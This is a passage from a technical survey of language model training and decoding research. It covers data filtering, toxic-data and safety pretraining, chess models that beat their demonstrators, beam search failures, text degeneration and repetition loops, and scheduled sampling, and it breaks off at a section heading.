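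Developers normally filter web text before pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that quality filters improved performance even when they removed more than 10% of the data. Models trained on data filtered for toxicity wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) advises using filters to remove bad text at scale, because a small selection of excellent text is not diverse enough for pretraining.

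Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power it is best not to filter the training data at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Most of the filters improved the smallest models. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted good text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, though this could take many passes through the data.

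Larger samples needed more computing power before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. The team extrapolates that training on 240 trillion unfiltered tokens of Common Crawl would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations to outperform training on text selected by one standard filter. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so they expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

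Their experiment measured how well models predict curated text, not how often they write bad text, but it helps to explain which bad text is harmful. The team added web pages with the words in random order, in twice the amount of the original text. A model with 330 million parameters became better at predicting ordinary pages on average, apparently because shuffled pages still show which words occur together. It did not improve on the first token of a page, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled. A large model can therefore learn from junk without imitating it in ordinary contexts, as long as the context shows whether the text is junk.

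False statements in otherwise normal text come with no such warning. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, and the myths in TruthfulQA are errors of this kind. The researchers briefly surveyed web pages related to exam questions on four subjects and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. That is reassuring for exam questions, but the ratio might well be different for popular myths.

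Training on some toxic text may even make toxic output easier to prevent. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. These posts made up as much as 25% of the data. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts about minority groups. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

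| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, as expected from imitation. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering damaged it, raising its log loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, but weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, which had a loss of 2.88.

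Li and colleagues explain this by how the models represent toxicity. A simple classifier could detect toxic text from the internal activations slightly more accurately in models whose training data included 4chan. If a model represents toxicity more distinctly, steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The benefit under steering peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the data and then declined. The experiment covered only one kind of bad text, and the best proportion could be quite different for a much larger model.

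They also pretrained models on clean data with a toxicity label on each text. Prompting these models for non-toxic text lowered the score to between 19 and 22, with a loss of about 2.7. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better on both measures. However, the clean data contained little toxic text to label, so this did not test labels on the 4chan mixture.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a more practical risk in *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics problems. The models rarely complied with harmful requests after the first fine-tuning, but the mathematics training undid much of this effect. The table shows how often they complied after the mathematics training. From the third row on, each row adds something to the data in the row above.

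| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus tags that mark unsafe text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the problem worse, and Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The later improvements came largely from new text written by language models, so they are only partly evidence for keeping the original bad text. The tags had to be there from the start, since about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded when the team introduced them only during fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic text to pretraining to improve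 a model's behaviour, and reports little loss of ability and no obvious need to filter the rest of the data.

Labels can improve ability as well as safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for quality on a five-step scale and put the grade in front of each document. They pretrained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on about 106 billion tokens, with grades only on the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data. Its average score on eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2.

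In a related run, the model trained with quality labels did only about as well as a normally trained one when the prompt left out the label. Training on text of mixed quality had taught the model to produce better answers than it gave by default, and the label made it produce them. Chen and colleagues suspected something similar of Codex.

The method did not always help. Cui and colleagues also continued training a model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Compared with the same training without labels, adding them raised the model's score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered it on another by 4.7. The extra mathematics training lowered its GSM8K score from 92.1 to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them, so labels reduced the loss but did not prevent it. Gains during supervised fine-tuning were about one or two points, probably because developers had already selected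 those datasets for quality.

### Chess models that beat their demonstrators

All these methods need some way to tell good text from bad. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that only imitates can do better than the people it learned from. They used chess, where ratings measure skill.

The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models received no ratings, rules or picture of the board. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

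At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always plays its most probable move, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, clearly stronger than any player in their training data. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose every position has ten legal moves and only one is best. One player always finds the best move in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames, and each picks at random in the other two phases. If the three phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 40% of the time.

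A model that fits their games perfectly, but has no information about which player it is imitating, averages the three players' move probabilities. In any position, it gives the best move a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10, or 40%, and each of the other nine moves 6.7%. With plain sampling, it therefore plays no better than the players. Sampling at temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, raises the best move's probability to 80%, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

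Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature, or something like it, is necessary for a model to outperform its best demonstrator in this setting. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have played in any given position, a perfectly fitted model under plain sampling scores exactly the average of the demonstrators, which cannot exceed the best one's score. Doing better requires a change to the sampling or the training. The plain-probability loss used on mathematics solutions sharpens a model's distribution during training, so some of its gains may come from the same effect.

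In real games, the improvement came from a few positions. The team compared moves at temperatures of 1 and 0.001 by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning after a move by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each particular blunder has a low probability, and the model avoids it at low temperature.

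The vote fails when demonstrators share an error. Suppose that in some position 60% of players make a tempting capture that loses the game, and 40% find the best move. Plain sampling gives the best move 40% of the time, but sampling near temperature zero almost never gives it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the vote works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety in the training data held back the model limited to 1500. In common positions, moves were less varied in the data with the higher limits. They also think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. However, the two successful models both reached only about 1500, so the limit could also be how much a model of this size can learn from written moves alone.

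Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, where there is usually one correct answer. Open-ended writing is different because the most probable text is often dull or repetitive. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the effect they found removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

Buggy examples led Codex to write worse code even when Chen and colleagues sampled its programs at a low temperature of 0.2. Some programming mistakes, such as forgetting that a user may name two planets in either order, may be so common that after a few buggy examples the faulty version becomes the most probable one.

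## Translations and stories: why the most probable text is often poor

Chess models played better than the people they had learned from when sampled at a temperature near zero. In translation and story writing, however, favouring the most probable output often makes the text worse. At the extreme, the model repeats itself endlessly or produces no text. Researchers have blamed the training objective, the decoding procedure and the model's own text.

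### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but the result may not be the most probable text. Suppose a translation can begin with "The" (probability 0.5) or "A" (probability 0.4). If the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A", greedy decoding produces a text with probability at most 0.15 and misses one with probability 0.36.

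Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. With a beam size of 10, it extends each of 10 partial texts by every token in the vocabulary, adds up the log probabilities and keeps the 10 most probable results. It stops when the most probable text on the list is complete. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam size of 1, while plain sampling involves no search.

Translation systems normally used beam search, and researchers noticed that very wide beams made translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a test in which quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

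In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds the most probable translation. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested it by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. The BLEU score measures a translation's overlap with a human translation.

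| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the token that marks the end of a text. This happened for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search gave good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable ones.

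An empty translation can be the most probable output even when it is very unlikely. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 is ten times more probable, although sampling would hardly ever produce it.

Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because the most probable translation that remained was often still less than half as long as the source sentence. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. The model could therefore rank translations of the right length reasonably well, but its probabilities were unreliable for comparing translations of different lengths.

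### A biased coin

The most probable outcome can be atypical even when a model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 110 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails. But about 3 × 10^25 sequences have exactly 70 heads, and only one has 100, so the number of heads will be between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time and almost never 100.

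Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the same is true of translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. The samples had roughly the same lengths and word patterns as human translations, while beam search usually gave shorter texts that matched the data less well. On text similar to the training data, an empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair. Those sentences usually had only one empty sample.

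Eikema and Aziz conclude that searching for the most probable translation is largely at fault, and that this translation is a poor guide to the model as a whole. But although plain samples from their models matched the overall statistics of human translations, they were not good enough individually to use. On English-to-German news, the average sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another automatic comparison with human translations, while beam search scored 34.9.

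Noise in the training data can also explain empty translations. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a perfectly fitted model whose training data sometimes contain one of ten bad outputs in place of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the most probable as long as less than a third of the data are bad. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, that limit falls to about 8 bad examples in 10^30. If one example in a trillion were bad, exact search would produce a bad abstract every time, while sampling would produce one about once in a trillion attempts.

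This account fits the failures on long sentences, which have more possible translations. Yoshida and colleagues tested an existing Chinese-to-English translation model and found that the probability of an empty output fell as sentences grew longer, but more slowly than the probability of each good translation.

Other kinds of noise harm sampling instead. Suppose each word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Plain sampling from a perfectly fitted model would produce ten misspellings per story on average, and only about one story in 38,000 would have none. The most probable story would have no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled right than wrong. Sampling at a low temperature helps at chess for the same reason.

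### Repetition in open-ended writing

Stories and articles can continue in far more ways than a translation can. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 continuations of web pages with each of several decoding methods. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The perplexities below measure how predictable each kind of text was to GPT-2.

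| Source of text | Perplexity | Ended in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, size 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human text. With a beam size of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately, the same failure as an empty translation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so text in which every word is as predictable as possible will not resemble human writing.

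Plain sampling had the opposite problem: its text was too improbable. In one continuation about stranded whales, it invented an animal called the "umidauda". The sampled text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text. Samples from a perfectly fitted model would match human text on average, so the gap shows that the model's probabilities are wrong. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the error to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together receive too much probability.

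Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of text changes with its probability. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations ranging from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons' good start to a football season, a continuation with a log probability of −74 carried on sensibly, while one at −14 soon began to copy the opening.

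Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than this turning point, so sampling rarely reaches the worst region, whereas a search for the most probable text leads directly to it. Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding all texts more probable than the turning point and favouring the more probable of the rest, but this did worse than ordinary methods that adjust probabilities one token at a time. Whole-text probability was therefore a poor guide to quality even after they removed the most probable texts.

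### How loops reinforce themselves

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, found repetitive loops in about 93% of GPT-2's greedy outputs and in fewer than 1% of its sampled ones. To study why loops persist, they placed a human-written sentence after an unrelated passage and measured how closely GPT-2's next words matched it, on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. For opening sentences of articles, the average was 0.15 after one appearance, 0.33 after two and 0.49 after three. For sentences from GPT-2's own loops, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.89.

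Even a perfectly fitted model could behave like this. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats the same sentence forever, while in all other documents each sentence has a 1% chance of repeating the previous one. At first, the chance of a repeat is 1.1%. It rises to 10% after one repeat, 91% after two, and 99.9% after three, because by then the document is almost certainly one that repeats forever. Learning these probabilities lowers a model's log loss, just as predicting more bugs in a buggy file lowers a code model's log loss.

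Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observed the same effect in a small transformer trained on an artificial path-finding task. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the model's probability of repeating a loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

### Objective, decoding or context?

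Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the likelihood objective itself. They argue that it fits the whole distribution and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only that token. As evidence, they gave a transformer human text and found that its most probable next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote.

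This comparison doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, because the most probable predictions can be less varied than the data even when the model fits perfectly. A perfect model of the biased coin would give tails a probability of 30%, but its most probable prediction for every toss would be heads.

Chiang and Chen think exposure bias is partly to blame. They compared 50 human continuations with the text GPT-2 wrote before it began to loop, and identified GPT-2's text in 78% of the pairs. GPT-2's internal activations had also moved away from those that human text produces. Exposure bias would cause this, but greedy text can look unnatural for other reasons, so the results do not prove that the drift caused the loops. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) found that errors do build up in this way in translation, but less than earlier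 work had claimed.

The strongest evidence suggests that decoding contributes to poor text, because the same GPT-2 model looped in 93% of texts with greedy decoding and almost never with sampling. But decoding cannot fully explain the problem, since plain sampling also produced nonsense that people would not write.

### Truncated sampling

Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before each random draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, such as 40. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the level is 0.90. The first three add up to 0.95, so nucleus sampling drops the fourth and divides the others by 0.95, giving 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

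Keeping a fixed number of tokens works better in some contexts than others. After "Barack", one or two tokens may hold nearly all the probability, and keeping 40 lets in bad ones. At the start of a sentence, hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and keeping 40 makes the text bland. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number to the context. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which used more than 38,000 ratings, it did best when quality mattered most, while all the methods did about equally well when diversity mattered most.

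In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) offer a theoretical reason why truncation works. They prove that dropping tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text. Truncation may still discard good but unusual words, and it does not change the model's underlying probabilities.

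### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation needs one good output, so Eikema and Aziz propose choosing the sample that most resembles the others. This is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Given samples y₁, …, y_S and a measure u of the similarity between two translations, it picks the sample h with the highest value of

score(h) = (1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

Suppose the samples are "The meeting is on Tuesday", "The meeting is Tuesday", "The meeting takes place on Tuesday" and an empty text. Each occurs once, so counting them does not single one out. Let u be the number of words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined, and let a sample's score be its average u across all four samples, including itself. The first sample scores 0.59, the second 0.56, the third 0.50 and the empty text at most 0.25. The first scores highest because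 it has the most in common with the others.

Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure. On test sentences in the Nepali and Sinhala language pairs, for which they had little training data, the method scored 26.0 on average, against 24.3 for beam search. On the German pairs it scored 34.4, against 37.1 for beam search. They also used METEOR to grade the final translations, which gave their method an advantage. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples, since the procedure compares every pair of samples. Minimum risk training applies a similar idea during training.

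### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues changed the training objective instead. At each position, they added a penalty for giving probability to words that had already appeared:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every earlier token c except the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, a wrong repeated token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6.

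This first step still uses human text as context. In a second step, the model continues an opening with greedy decoding, and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. The second step took only 1,500 updates. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats in greedy continuations of Wikipedia articles.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
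|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.6% | |

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the maximum-likelihood model 82% of the time. When the maximum-likelihood model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the new model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the new model 83% of the time in that second comparison.

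Welleck and colleagues take these gains as evidence against the likelihood objective. But the more effective penalty also trained the model on its own text, so the result fits the exposure-bias explanation equally well. The penalty on human text also lowers the probability of repeated words, which people often have good reason to use.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports that unlikelihood training almost eliminated repeated phrases within each of GPT-2's greedy outputs, but made the outputs more similar to one another. Their similarity score rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

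### Loops in reasoning models

Later training reduces some of these problems. Yoshida and colleagues found that an empty response was the most probable output for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to answer users. Repetition also became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but Pipis and colleagues report that it returned with reasoning models.

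They tested open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped 76% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, which wrote its training examples. A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would not loop more than the teacher.

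Pipis and colleagues show how maximum likelihood can cause this. Suppose a teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. If the student model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it lowers its log loss by giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always selects it.

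Raising the temperature lets the model escape a loop, but the model still hasn't learned the right step. In the path-finding task, a model sampled at temperature 1 wrote 67 tokens on average, against 25 for a perfect learner. Real student models also wrote longer answers than their teachers at high temperatures. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when learning errors are large.

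Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove loops. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had extra reinforcement learning, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning. QwQ-32B's low rate shows that a reasoning model need not loop often on these problems, but QwQ-32B differs from the other models in too many ways to identify the cause.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Ordinary instruction-tuned models looped on 18% to 25% of the problems, nearly always by repeating digits. Reasoning models were much more likely to repeat whole statements, and one did so on 45% of the problems. Higher temperatures reduced looping, but repeated digits remained a problem even at temperature 1. The 2025 commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of these problems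 in their thinking modes and on none of the 2025 AIME problems.

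## Scheduled sampling: training a model on its own output

The more effective of the two unlikelihood penalties trained GPT-2-style models on text they had generated themselves. The idea of training a learner on its own behaviour came from imitation learning, where researchers taught programs to drive cars and play games by copying an expert. They worked out how fast a learner's errors can build up and found a remedy, but it needs an expert who can correct the learner in any situation, and such an expert is hard to find for text.

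### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a learner copies an expert by behaviour cloning and chooses wrongly in a share e of the situations the expert encountered. Each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost over T steps can grow with the square of T:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T² × e

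One factor of T comes from the chance of at least one mistake, which can be as high as T × e. The other appears because a single mistake can put the learner in an unfamiliar state, where it may get every remaining step wrong.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of 100 steps can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

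The true damage can be smaller and still be serious. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem:

expected mistakes = T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)] / (4e) + 1/2

Copying a 0 or a 1 over and over is a simple task that follows this formula. Suppose a model repeats the previous symbol 99% of the time and switches to the other one 1% of the time. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, it makes one mistake in 100 symbols on average. If it is given its own output, every symbol after a switch is wrong until it switches back, and the average rises to about 29. At much lower error rates, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes in the second case.

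### DAgger: asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

For DAgger, the bound becomes

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + u × T × e + a constant

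Here e is the error rate in situations the learners reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can steer back onto the road within a few seconds, u stays small however long the journey is. With u = 1, T = 100 and e = 0.01, the middle term is 1 instead of 100. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

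Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods on two video games. A person supplied the correct steering in Super Tux Kart, and a planning program supplied the correct moves in Super Mario Bros.

Applying DAgger to text would require someone to read thousands of unfinished and possibly nonsensical passages and supply the best next word for each. Ranzato and colleagues note that computing this word is generally intractable. Developers can now use a stronger language model to supply it, but no such model existed in 2015.

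Some tasks do provide the right answer automatically. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that searches for the two to four documents needed to answer a question. It finds them one at a time, and each search uses the question plus everything found so far. Even if the program has picked up wrong documents, the right next step is to find a needed document that is still missing, so the researchers could label every situation automatically.

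After training only on correct search histories, the program found a missing document in 67% of searches with a clean history and 28% of searches with a wrong document in the history. Some of the searches in the second group were harder anyway, since deleting the wrong documents from their histories raised the success rate by only 11 percentage points. Training on the program's own searches made it much better at recovering from mistakes. Adding artificial mistakes to correct histories produced about half of this improvement. The rest depended on repeatedly collecting the mistakes that the current version of the program made.

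### The scheduled sampling algorithm

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models partly on their own output without an expert. Their method uses the human-written reference text as a substitute for the expert's answer. It processes each training example as follows:

1. The model predicts the next token from the context so far.
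2. The training program computes the log loss on the reference token at that position, as in ordinary training.
3. With probability q, the program adds the reference token to the context. Otherwise it adds a token drawn from the model's prediction.
4. The process moves to the next position and starts again.

Training begins with q = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and q then falls so that the model receives more of its own output as it improves. One schedule sets q = k / (k + exp(i/k)) for training batch i. With k = 1,000, q is about 0.99 after 2,300 batches, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.04 after 10,000.

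The method has to build each context one token at a time, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out. This hardly slowed training for Bengio and colleagues, because their recurrent networks already processed text in order. But with this method, a transformer could no longer train on all positions of a text in one pass.

Bengio and colleagues trained models to write captions for 75,000 photographs and tested them on another 5,000. Both scores in the table measure overlap with captions written by people.

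| Training method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words in place of the model's own | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Only the model's own words as context | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The team also won a 2015 captioning competition with an entry that used scheduled sampling. However, putting random words in the context produced about a fifth of the improvement in BLEU-4 and half of the improvement in CIDEr. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from noise in the context, which can reduce overfitting, rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

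Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy on grammatical parsing from 86.5 to 88.1. Bengio and colleagues had only 40,000 training examples for this task, and they could not tell whether the gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use.

### Why the objective is inconsistent

The reference text is a poor substitute for an expert because each of its words continues its own earlier words rather than the model's. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference reads "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the reference's fifth word, "walk", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "I took a walk walk".

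Huszár proved that this flaw remains even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. The two-word texts from the discussion of KL divergence show why. Half are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". Suppose the model has learned to start with "New" and "Los" equally often, and q is 0.5.

In half of the training steps, the program keeps the real first word, and "York" always follows "New". In the other half, it replaces the real first word with one drawn from the model. The model may draw "New" when the reference is "Los Angeles", and the loss then trains it to write "Angeles" after "New". Since the model draws the word independently of the reference, "York" and "Angeles" are equally common targets in these steps. Across all steps where the context is "New", the target is therefore "York" 75% of the time and "Angeles" 25% of the time.

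A model that minimises this loss writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" a quarter of the time, or half the time if q falls to zero. A model that matched the data exactly would have an infinite loss, because it would give "Angeles" zero probability after "New".

In general, once the model has learned the first token correctly, the best prediction for the second is

Q(second | first) = q × P(second | first) + (1 − q) × P(second)

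The last term does not depend on the first token. As q falls, training pushes the model towards learning which tokens are common at each position, regardless of what came before. Huszár compares the resulting model to a simple counter. Such a model might recover well from its mistakes, but only because earlier tokens don't affect its predictions.

Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling worked in the captioning competition partly because the team stopped training before the model reached this optimum. The objection is also weaker when the input almost determines the output. Most sentences have only one correct grammatical structure, so the reference symbol at a given position is usually right whatever the model wrote before it. In that case the two terms of the formula agree. This could explain why scheduled sampling helped with parsing, but it does little to answer the objection for open-ended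 writing.

### MIXER: rewarding whole texts

Another way to avoid mismatched targets is to let the model write a complete text and score the result. Ranzato and colleagues did this with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE, which minimises

loss = −(average score of texts drawn from the model)

The model generates a text, and an automatic measure such as BLEU or ROUGE scores it against the reference. Training makes the chosen words more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. There is no target word for the model to copy at each position, so a repetition such as "walk walk" would only lower the score.

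An untrained model can't learn this way because, with about 10,000 possible words at each position, its random texts almost never score well. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to work. Their solution, MIXER, starts with a model trained by maximum likelihood. For a 15-word headline, it might keep using log loss on the first 12 words and let the model write the last three. The model writes the last six words in the next stage and the whole headline by the fifth.

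The table compares the methods using greedy decoding. The headline scores are ROUGE-2 and the others are BLEU.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German-to-English translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER did best on every task, while scheduled sampling helped with translation and made headlines worse. But MIXER was trained on the same measures that Ranzato and colleagues used to test it. A headline model trained to raise ROUGE improved on that measure but scored 5.8 on BLEU, another measure of overlap, compared with 8.2 for the maximum-likelihood model. The gains may therefore be poor evidence of how good the headlines were to read.

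### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, also trained on whole texts, and reported significant improvements over maximum likelihood for several pairs of languages. For each sentence, the method draws a set S of candidate translations from the model and minimises their average error:

risk = Σ Q(y) × error(y), where Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

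Both sums run over the candidates in S. This method compares each candidate with a human translation, whereas minimum Bayes risk decoding compares the candidates with each other.

The exponent α controls how much weight the more probable candidates receive. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 candidates per sentence and α = 0.005, and defined the error as 1 minus a version of BLEU. With an exponent this small, a candidate that is 1,000 times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight. Training therefore weights all the candidates nearly equally, including those the model would rarely produce.

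### Were the gains real?

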